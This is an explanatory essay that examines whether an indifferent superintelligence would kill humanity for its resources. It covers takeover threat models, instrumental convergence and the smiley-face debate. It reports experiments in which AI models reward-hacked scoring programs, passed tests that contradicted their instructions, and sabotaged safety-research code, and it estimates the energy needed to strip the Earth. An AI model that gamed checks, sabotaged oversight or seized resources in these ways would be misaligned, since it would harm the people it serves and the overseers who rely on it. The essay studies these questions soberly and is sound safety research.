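# Would a superintelligence destroy humanity for its atoms, and would it be cheap to keep every human mind?

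## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among the companies that aim to build one. Researchers disagree about whether humanity would survive it. One of the older reasons for doubt is the resource-use argument that a superintelligence with a goal unrelated to people would use up the matter and energy they depend on, killing everyone as a side effect.

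The idea predates the current AI industry. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build bigger computers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over resources in this way. Amadori and colleagues quote a version from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which the AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing another goal.

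In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI, or a group of AIs, gains effectively all power over what happens on Earth.
2. Its final goal gives exactly zero weight to human survival, and nobody else gives it a reason to keep people alive.
3. More matter and more energy would serve that goal.
4. People depend on matter and energy that the AI can take.
5. So the AI takes them, and people die without ever having been a target.

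Premise 4 covers both the resources people use that the AI wants and the useful resources that make up their bodies. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions both. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's much-quoted line about atoms concerns only human bodies, but losing sunlight or farmland would kill people just as surely.

The whole argument depends on the AI not caring about humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy humanity. He acknowledges that anyone who expects extinction also needs a separate argument that AIs will not care.

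### Takeover and indifference

Premise 1 describes a takeover in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from an AI safety group, defines "misaligned" fairly strictly. The AIs must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans may be controlling them. The definition excludes AIs that get their power from humans through deals they mostly honour, as well as futures in which digital successors of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

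Indifference, in premise 2, means giving exactly zero weight to human survival. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, illustrates the idea with the sea mink, which hunters drove extinct although nobody set out to exterminate it. He thinks nearly all careful writers on the subject have rejected the hostile robots of film and focus on danger from indifference instead. The analogy is imperfect because hunters wanted minks for something, whereas an indifferent AI might have no use for people beyond their material. Eden also uses the word for a well-meaning AI that misunderstands what people value, but that is a different failure, and the resource-use argument depends on indifference in the strict sense of zero weight.

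### Any goal, any intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to a final goal, as most people want money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) based his account of machine motivation on two theses about such goals.

The argument rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He deliberately uses pointless goals as examples, such as an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent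 system that urgently wants to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence allows a superintelligence to count sand without ever deciding that it is a waste of time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this preference is irrational, but the man could be an excellent planner either way. Similarly, there might be moral truths that would move anybody who fully grasped them, and a machine might plan superbly while lacking the ability to grasp them.

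The thesis shows that an AI satisfying premise 2 could exist, but not how likely anyone is to build one. Bostrom also guesses that a goal like computing pi would probably be easier to build into an AI than human-like values.

### Different goals, same means

Premise 3 rests on Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included acquiring resources, protecting themselves and guarding their goals against change. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that agents would seek resources because most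 goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, yet filing them is a fairly convergent goal because it averts trouble that would interfere with other goals. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values.

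On this account, even a modest goal can give an AI a reason to acquire more resources. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI keeps going if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or for one that faces rivals of similar strength.

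Tarsney (2025) formalizes the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent faces a decision tree that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected *u*. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws *u* at random. Two of his conditions on the draw concern fairness between goals. The draw must be symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, and it must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. Roughly, a goal *g* is convergent if an agent with a randomly drawn *u* is more likely than not to pursue *g*.

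In a toy case, an agent can either keep two of three possible outcomes open or settle now for the third. If its goal is drawn at random without favoring any outcome, then, ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best by that goal. The agent therefore keeps its options open with probability 2/3, a figure calculated without any information about its actual goal.

Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal on several definitions of power. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so in many situations we can't predict an agent's choices from the thesis without information about its final goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and premise 1 assumes an AI that had such a chance and succeeded.

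Whether any of this supports fears of catastrophe is a matter of dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often travel under one name:

- Some things would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- They would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, permanently disempowers humanity.

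Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish the strongest claim. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but this doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

The resource-use argument splits this burden between two premises. Premise 3 only has to establish that the resources are useful. Premise 2 is needed to conclude that an AI would take them regardless of who dies, because an agent that gives people zero weight has no reason to forgo the gain for their sake. Thorstad's bank customer has other values that hold him back, so the example bears mainly on whether real AIs would satisfy premise 2.

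### Three routes to extinction

A takeover could kill everyone in other ways too, and writers often run them together. Redwood Research sorts the deaths by cause.

**Killing to win or keep power.** AIs might target people because mass killing could make a takeover more likely to succeed or help the AIs keep power afterwards. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Soares describes a version of this motive alongside the resource-use argument: humanity might build a second superintelligence, and the first would prefer not to have a rival.

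**Resource use.** The AIs' industrial expansion boils the oceans, strips the biosphere for energy and material, or dismantles the planet, killing people even if no one planned their deaths.

**Wanting people dead.** Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with goals specifically about humans, and those goals might involve killing them. Redwood Research includes in this category an AI that changes people so drastically, without their informed consent, that it has effectively killed them.

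Redwood Research thinks an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion, but is unlikely to do much to stop AIs from killing people to gain power or because they want people dead. It guesses that, if AIs take over, there is a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion, a 4% chance through AIs that want people dead, and a 5% chance through the takeover itself, assuming expansion has not already caused extinction. The total is roughly 25%. These are one person's rough numbers, from notes labeled as low-effort. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares's post, thinks deaths from pure indifference are possible but less likely than deaths from conflict between AIs, from a weak AI's struggle to take over, or from AIs with preferences about more than resources.

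*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die according to whether they result from an intent to kill. In four of its five pathways, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself have that intent. Extinction through resource use fits the remaining pathway, in which nobody intends to kill.

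In practice the causes may overlap. Levin objects in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that humans would fight back, so they would die passively and incidentally only if they were disempowered almost instantly and totally. An AI that met resistance while expanding would have a reason to kill for power as well as for materials. This complication doesn't arise under Premise 1, which assumes that the contest is already over.

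### Extinction and disempowerment

Disempowerment means that humans survive without control over their future. Much of the best-known work on AI risk argues that this could happen and leaves open whether humans would go extinct. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from the claims that powerful planning systems will become feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. Some of the misaligned systems then seek power, and eventually they disempower practically all of humanity. Carlsmith's last premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. None of his premises requires everyone to die. He first put the chance of the whole sequence happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he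 raised that estimate to more than 10%.

Amadori and colleagues use "extinction doctrine" for a family of views that also includes permanent subjugation. Their reasons are that extinction is the most common prediction in that family and that the alternatives are of similar magnitude.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, each needing its own evidence. People live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster, so anyone predicting extinction in particular has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The resource-use argument provides one explanation. If premise 4 is true on a large enough scale, the losses reach every refuge at once.

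Redwood Research counts a takeover as causing extinction if it results in every human being dead within 300 years. People who agreed to continue as emulations, computer programs that reproduce the workings of their particular brains, count as alive, but people whom an AI turned into emulations without their consent, and who would object on reflection, count as dead.

### The cheap-to-keep reply

Sparing humanity would probably take well under a billionth of the resources such an AI would eventually control, by Redwood Research's estimate, and even less if people lived on as emulations. So if the AI cared even slightly about human survival, that might be enough to keep everyone alive.

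The reply challenges premise 2. It doesn't refute premise 3, because a billionth is still more than nothing to an agent that gives people exactly zero weight. Seven cases test different parts of the argument, and all assume the AI has the power the argument attributes to it.

| Case | Part of the argument it tests |
|---|---|
| A machine trained on human smiles | Premise 2: whether training meant to please people could leave a goal with no weight on their survival |
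| A paperclip factory | Premises 3 and 4: what the Earth is worth as material and fuel |
| A gap in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun | Premises 3 and 4: what it would cost to leave the Earth its sunlight |
| An AI with a very small wish to keep humans alive | Premise 2: whether slight care is likely, and whether it is enough |
| Every human mind running on computers | Premise 4: how little matter and energy people could live on |
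| Brain scans kept for trade, and an AI that may be in a test | Premise 2: whether anyone else could give an indifferent AI a reason to spare people |
| Uploads, shelters or an intact Earth | Step 5: which of these outcomes counts as people surviving |

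## The machine trained on human smiles

The story of an AI that fills the galaxy with smiley faces began as a criticism of a safety proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued against controlling intelligent machines with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought laws were inevitably ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. He wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans.

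In Hibbard's plan, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine as its innate values, so that it would learn to repeat behavior that made people happy and avoid behavior that made them unhappy. The complex machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and act on those predictions. Hibbard recognized that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

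Yudkowsky attacked the plan in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Suppose a neural network has learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. If it also put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human, a superintelligence that took its values from that network might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The AI would seem to work well during development and fail once it was smarter than its programmers. Yudkowsky circulated a draft in 2006, and most of the argument with Hibbard took place on mailing lists that June.

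### Two concepts that fit the same pictures

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a reply to Hibbard, explains the problem with an old story about the US Army. Researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photos perfectly. The Pentagon tests the network itself and finds it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky never found the story's original source and says it may not be true, but the mistake it describes is familiar in machine learning.

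The mistake is possible because more than one concept always fits a set of examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is a rule that sorts every possible image into "smile" or "not a smile", there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each new labeled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After a million examples, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) remain, and exactly half of them classify any given unseen image as a smile.

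Nearly all of these concepts are gibberish that no practical system would learn. Learning works because every learner has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to settle on some concepts before others. If that bias favors a concept the trainers didn't intend, they can't detect the error from the examples, because both concepts fit them.

Suppose a machine is trained on nine photos. Three show happy people smiling, three show people frowning, and the others show a cat, a boat and a car. The trainers want it to learn *happy person*, which applies when somebody is smiling out of happiness. It might instead learn *smile shape*, which applies to any pair of eyes above an upturned mouth.

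Suppose the machine chooses between two outcomes by counting the instances of its concept in each. In the first, all 8 billion people are happy and smiling. In the second, the machine turns one gram of carbon into molecular smiley faces. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so if each face takes a thousand atoms, the gram yields about 5 × 10^19 faces.

| | *Happy person* | *Smile shape* |
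|---|---|---|
| Each photo of a happy person smiling | 1 | 1 |
| Each photo of a person frowning | 0 | 0 |
| Each photo of the cat, boat or car | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone alive is happy and smiling | 8 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^9 |
| One gram of carbon becomes smiley faces | 0 | 5 × 10^19 |

The concepts give the same result for all nine photos but rank the two outcomes in opposite order. The gram of carbon scores about six billion times higher on *smile shape* than universal happiness does.

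Someone looking through ordinary photographs might never find a case that fits one concept but not the other. A strong optimizer, meaning an agent that searches a huge range of options for the one with the highest score, is likely to find such cases without trying to. Smile shapes with no person attached take far fewer resources to make than happy people, so a search for the largest number of smile shapes leads to smiles without people.

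In an email of 6 June, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever gets the chance to correct it for making them. By the time it can, the vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns. In his retelling in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the AI's early success in making real people smile looks like experimental proof that the method works.

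One reader thought *Magical Categories* had left out deception. The reader argued that the few smiles a young AI could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with what it could make later, and that once it understood this, it would behave well mainly to fool them. The example doesn't depend on deception, because a machine with no idea of deceiving anyone would also behave well as long as the only smiles it could produce were on people.

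More training photos might solve the smiley-face problem, but the AI would still be pursuing smiles, which are only evidence of the happiness Hibbard wanted for people. Yudkowsky imagines that Hibbard succeeds in giving an AI a concept that covers every human facial expression he would call a smile and nothing else. The AI would then have a reason to wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them.

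### Unable to tell, or able to tell and indifferent

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley-face story contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence could not tell the two apart. Yudkowsky didn't hold that view, although his chapter could be read that way because it asked how a network would classify a smiley face. In an email on 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell them apart, and that an ordinary neural network could too. The pictures alone are enough to show that they differ, but sorting them into good and bad examples requires a standard from somewhere else. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with the Mona Lisa. A person classifying artworks would probably say that she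 is smiling, even though she is only paint, but would not want an AI to make more Mona Lisas in place of happy people.

The second claim is that the AI can tell the difference and doesn't care. Both can be true. A machine that counts smile shapes might know exactly what Hibbard meant and accurately predict his horror. It could use that knowledge to plan around him and still rank the outcomes the same way.

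Hibbard's 2001 design separates the part that recognizes happiness from the part that plans. Simple machines learn to recognize happiness, designers freeze the result, and a far more intelligent system then works to satisfy the frozen recognizer. Hibbard argued that by the time anybody could build a superintelligence, hard-wired recognition would be more accurate than a human's. It might well be more accurate on human faces, but that would not establish how it would judge objects that a superintelligence had designed to score highly.

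Hibbard (2006) made a better argument on 15 June. He wrote that people broadly agree on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify as they do if agreement with humans reinforced its classifications. He had proposed a system of this kind in 2004 and described it in his first email of the exchange (Hibbard 2006). One set of processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, with human agreement as the reward. Another set would learn how to act, with the happiness recognized by the first set as the reward.

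By then he had given up hard-wiring. He told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs, because a machine also has to recognize agreement. He imagined tiny molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" in place of the tiny smiles.

The speakers show that a second layer can have the same gap as the first, but not that every learner would have it. Hibbard complained, with some justice, that Yudkowsky kept choosing examples that failed for trivial reasons. On 7 June Hibbard (2006) listed six conditions for a fair test case. The AI would recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning as people changed. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gave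 it no reason simply to change the number of people, and it would weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness. It would also model what made each person happy in the long term and how people affected one another. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic* and didn't work through it.

Hibbard (2012) later acknowledged in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He said this flaw affected the 2001 idea and later versions, up to a 2008 paper in which the AI was supposed to value people's long-term life satisfaction. None of his six conditions rules it out, because a person altered to be content with very little is still alive, human and happy. He called the smiley-face argument moot and replaced the old idea with the one in a new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. According to Hibbard's web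 page *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, that paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, the earlier name of Yudkowsky's organization.

He remained confident that machines could learn what people value. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he discussed the fear that an AI would exterminate people to reuse their atoms. He argued that any reasonable person would give this outcome the lowest possible value, that an accurate model of human values would do the same, and that an AI acting on that model would therefore stop gathering atoms long before that point. He also thought that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values.

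Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, accepted that such a machine could learn human values but denied that it would be motivated to act on them. He compared getting the first superintelligence to act on human values with making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. He was more worried about an AI that understood its rich and powerful owners perfectly and dominated everyone else for their benefit.

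Hibbard's reasoning about atoms is sound for an AI whose final goal is an accurate model of human values. Such an AI isn't indifferent, so it doesn't satisfy premise 2 of the resource-use argument. His disagreement with Muehlhauser was about how hard it would be to build one.

### Too literal to be dangerous?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore went further than Hibbard. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argued that an AI as literal as the one in the story would be too incoherent to threaten anybody. The title refers to a related machine that is supposed to make people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip.

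Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know its own reasoning was fallible. It would know that many of its abstract concepts have unclear edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short, so its conclusion can depend on where it stopped. When the programmers tell it that the smiley-face plan is the product of this kind of error, the story can continue only if the AI replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, once the system has reached a conclusion, no evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong can make it reconsider. He thinks no coherent mind could hold the doctrine while knowing how fallible it was, and that an AI built that way would probably notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

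Loosemore traces the mistake to one picture of AI, in which a system manipulates logical statements, has explicit goals and calculates which action best serves them. Nobody had come close to building a general intelligence that way. He points to about seven billion intelligences of another type, human beings, and describes their thinking as a great many weak constraints adjusting to one another. No single badly written goal could take over a mind like that.

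The best reply came from a reader in an online discussion of the paper, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* The smiley-face AI could be perfectly humble about its logical beliefs, but it never doubts its goal, because the goal isn't a belief that could turn out to be false. When the programmers protest, it gets excellent evidence about what they meant, but that evidence would change its plan only if its goal referred to what they meant. Its goal refers only to the number of smile shapes in the galaxy, which doesn't depend on anybody's intentions.

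In the same discussion, Loosemore recalled that Omohundro had agreed without hesitation that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs he and others were describing. This is Loosemore's memory of the conversation, and Omohundro may have been agreeing only that the AIs' goals were fixed.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an enormously powerful genie that follows precise specifications and lacks common sense. Loosemore sees this literalness as the same as his doctrine. The paper defines intelligence narrowly, much as Bostrom does, so a machine can count as intelligent without questioning its goals. Loosemore calls such definitions sleight of hand. He may be right about ordinary usage, but a machine that was very good at achieving its goals would be dangerous whether or not people called it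 intelligent.

Loosemore's argument is better on a smaller point. Yudkowsky had considered code that made an AI check its goals against the programmers' intentions, and had worried that the AI would rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that was supposed to ask before acting would rewire them first. The AI in Yudkowsky's example maximizes the programmers' satisfaction with its code, and rewiring them serves that goal. An AI with a firm rule to ask before doing anything is a different design, so the example doesn't apply to it.

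So Loosemore's objection applies to some possible machines. An AI that treated its instructions as imperfect evidence of what people wanted would have a reason to stop when they objected. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces AIs like that.

### Experiments on stand-in goals

Current language models resemble Loosemore's second type of mind more than his first. They are neural networks with no programmed goal statement, and they are very sensitive to context. Yet researchers have found them optimizing a measurable proxy for what people requested, usually a score or a set of software tests.

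METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a set of research-engineering tasks, each scored by a program (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In 39 of 128 runs, about 30%, the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In one task, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and submitted the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. METR found such behavior in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a second set of tasks, mostly ones where the model couldn't read the scoring code. When METR asked, the model could recognize that this kind of behavior went against what users wanted.

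*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the cheating more cleanly by altering the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant that the model had put passing the tests above following the instructions. On one set of altered problems, taken from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated.

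These results bear on the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky because capable systems exploited the difference between the intended goal and its stand-in. In METR's case, the model also seems to have understood the intention well enough, so this looks like a small example of the second claim, that an AI can tell the difference and pursue the score anyway. That makes Hibbard's confidence that a machine smart enough to know what people mean will act on it look less justified.

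These experiments are much weaker evidence for a superintelligence with a smiley-face goal. The models exploited a scoring program within a single task. Neither experiment tested whether a model had high scores as a final goal, or would pursue them across tasks and gather resources to do so. A change of prompt can also largely switch off the behavior, so it hardly resembles the fixed goal in Yudkowsky's story.

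In a third experiment, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

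These experiments complicate the smiley-face story because training did not simply install what it rewarded. The model was rewarded for passing tests, but it learned something broader than wanting to pass them, and what it learned depended on how the researchers had framed the cheating. Similarly, a machine trained on smiles might not want smile shapes at all, and its goal could be harder to predict. The experiments don't measure how often such a goal would leave out human survival, or how much current models care about people.

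### What a smile-maker would want with people

Some failed attempts to make people happy would produce an AI that isn't indifferent to them. Hibbard's six conditions count the dead as maximally unhappy, so an AI built on them would have a strong reason to keep people alive, though perhaps in a form they would have hated. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine told to satisfy human desires might rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They also think a machine told to minimize human suffering would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly. The resource-use argument doesn't cover that machine, because killing people would be its aim.

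The AI that counts smile shapes fits the argument best. It gives no weight to anyone's survival for its own sake. A living person is useful to it as a source of smiles, but a very poor one. By the arithmetic above, a gram of carbon could yield more smile shapes than all of humanity smiling at once.

A preference for smiley faces would not by itself kill anyone, and a machine with a gram of carbon and no way to get more would be harmless. But to fill the world with smiley faces, the machine would need matter and energy, as it would for almost any other goal according to the thesis of instrumental convergence. Each extra gram of carbon is enough for another 5 × 10^19 faces, and the goal gives the machine no reason to take the carbon from rocks rather than from forests, crops or people.

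## The paperclip factory and the value of the Earth as material and fuel

A machine that makes paperclips would have the same use for the Earth as one that makes smiley faces. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom gave no figures, and he did not say what the machine would take from the Earth or which step in taking it would kill people.

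Minsky's machine, designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, might take over the Earth's resources even though its task has an end. Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the AI searches for plans with the highest probability of proving the conjecture, and leaving any resources to people would lower that probability.

Settling the hypothesis took far less than a planet's resources. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had found every step valid. This doesn't refute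 Minsky's example, which was about an AI that maximizes its probability of success and has the power to take whatever helps. Such an AI could still use more computers after finding a proof, just as the AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep recounting them. But nobody now has a reason to give a machine this goal, so the example is only an illustration.

### The remark about atoms

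In his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI would feel neither hatred nor love for people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The line follows a passage about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with such machines could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and human bodies are a tiny part of that matter. He thought this would be fatal unless the AI took account of the effects on living things. People usually quote the line without this context, which makes it sound as though the AI would target human bodies.

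Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Spectator's reviewer quoted the atoms line as something Yudkowsky had said elsewhere. In *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Hiscott (2025) picks out a comparison with orangutans. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, but people destroy their habitat for the land. Around the time of publication, Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

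The orangutan version of the argument is much better than the atoms version, because human bodies are worth so little as material or fuel. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for four small paperclips. All 8 billion people together contain at most 32,000 tonnes, and the world's steelworks make that much steel in about nine minutes. Used as fuel, everyone's bodies would yield roughly 4 × 10^18 joules, which humanity now uses in two to three days and the Sun gives off in 10 nanoseconds.

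An indifferent AI might still take the iron in a human body, since it could make four more paperclips. But an argument that AI would cause extinction shouldn't depend on this. The AI could do at least four larger things with the Earth or the Sun that would kill people: burn the biosphere, take the planet apart, block the sunlight, or overheat the surface.

### Burning the biosphere

In his post on why an indifferent AI would kill everyone, Soares points out that animals eat plants and other animals because they contain a lot of energy. An AI could use that energy to think or build faster. If it wanted to spread through the universe, it could launch its probes sooner and reach some galaxies before the expansion of space carried them too far away.

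All living matter on Earth holds about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning it would release about 4 × 10^7 joules per kilogram of carbon, so the total is

5.5 × 10^14 kg × 4 × 10^7 J/kg ≈ 2 × 10^22 J.

The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so the whole biosphere is worth some 50 microseconds of it.

Soares also recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he warns that he hadn't done the calculation for years. Nearly all living matter is on or under land, which covers about 1.5 × 10^14 square metres, so an average square metre of land holds about 1.3 × 10^8 joules. Averaged over day and night and all latitudes, the ground receives about 185 watts per square metre, or 1.6 × 10^7 joules a day. The ratio for average land is therefore about eight, which is close to his figure. It would be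 higher for a forest and much lower for a desert. For the Earth's whole surface it is only about two and a half, because the open sea holds very little life per square metre.

But burning the biosphere would give the AI energy only once, while sunlight would keep arriving every day. Suppose a power station turned 35% of the heat from burning into electricity, and a solar panel on the same land turned 20% of the sunlight into electricity. The panel would match the power station's total output in about 15 days. After that, the land would be worth more to the AI than the living things on it.

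The AI's gain would depend heavily on when it did this. The biosphere holds about 30 years' worth of humanity's present energy use, which would be a substantial gain for an AI that had just taken over an economy the size of humanity's. An AI that already had most of the Sun's output would gain only 50 microseconds' worth of its energy supply.

This route would need harvesting machines, furnaces and enough robots to run them, which is mundane technology compared with what the other routes need. People would die mainly of hunger, because the AI would have burned the crops, the livestock and everything else people could gather to eat. They wouldn't suffocate, because burning all living things would use up only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the atmosphere. It would also add around 260 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the present 425 or so, before the oceans absorbed some of it. That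 alone would change the climate severely but probably wouldn't end humanity.

### Taking the Earth apart

Paperclips need iron, which makes up about a third of the Earth's mass. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, mention that an AI might instead turn the planet into a swarm of solar collectors or into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

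Most of the Earth's iron is in the core, so the AI would have to lift away the rest of the planet to get all of it. Gravity sets a minimum price. For a sphere of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R*, the energy needed to move every part of it infinitely far from every other part is

*E* = 3*GM*²/5*R*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The Earth's mass and radius give 2.2 × 10^32 joules. The true figure is nearer 2.5 × 10^32, because the core is denser than the rock above it. Dividing by the Sun's output gives about 650,000 seconds, or seven and a half days.

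The estimate of a week assumes that the AI already collects all of the Sun's light and wastes none of it. With only the 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that strike the Earth, the job would take more than 45 million years. Fusion wouldn't easily supply the rest of the energy. Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is relatively easy to fuse, but all of it would supply only about a fifteenth of the energy needed. Ordinary hydrogen would supply plenty, but it is enormously harder to fuse.

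An AI that wanted to take the whole planet apart would almost certainly build collectors around the Sun first. Unless it deliberately let some light through, people would die from the loss of sunlight before the dismantling got far. Dismantling is therefore unlikely to be the cause of extinction, even though no one could survive it.

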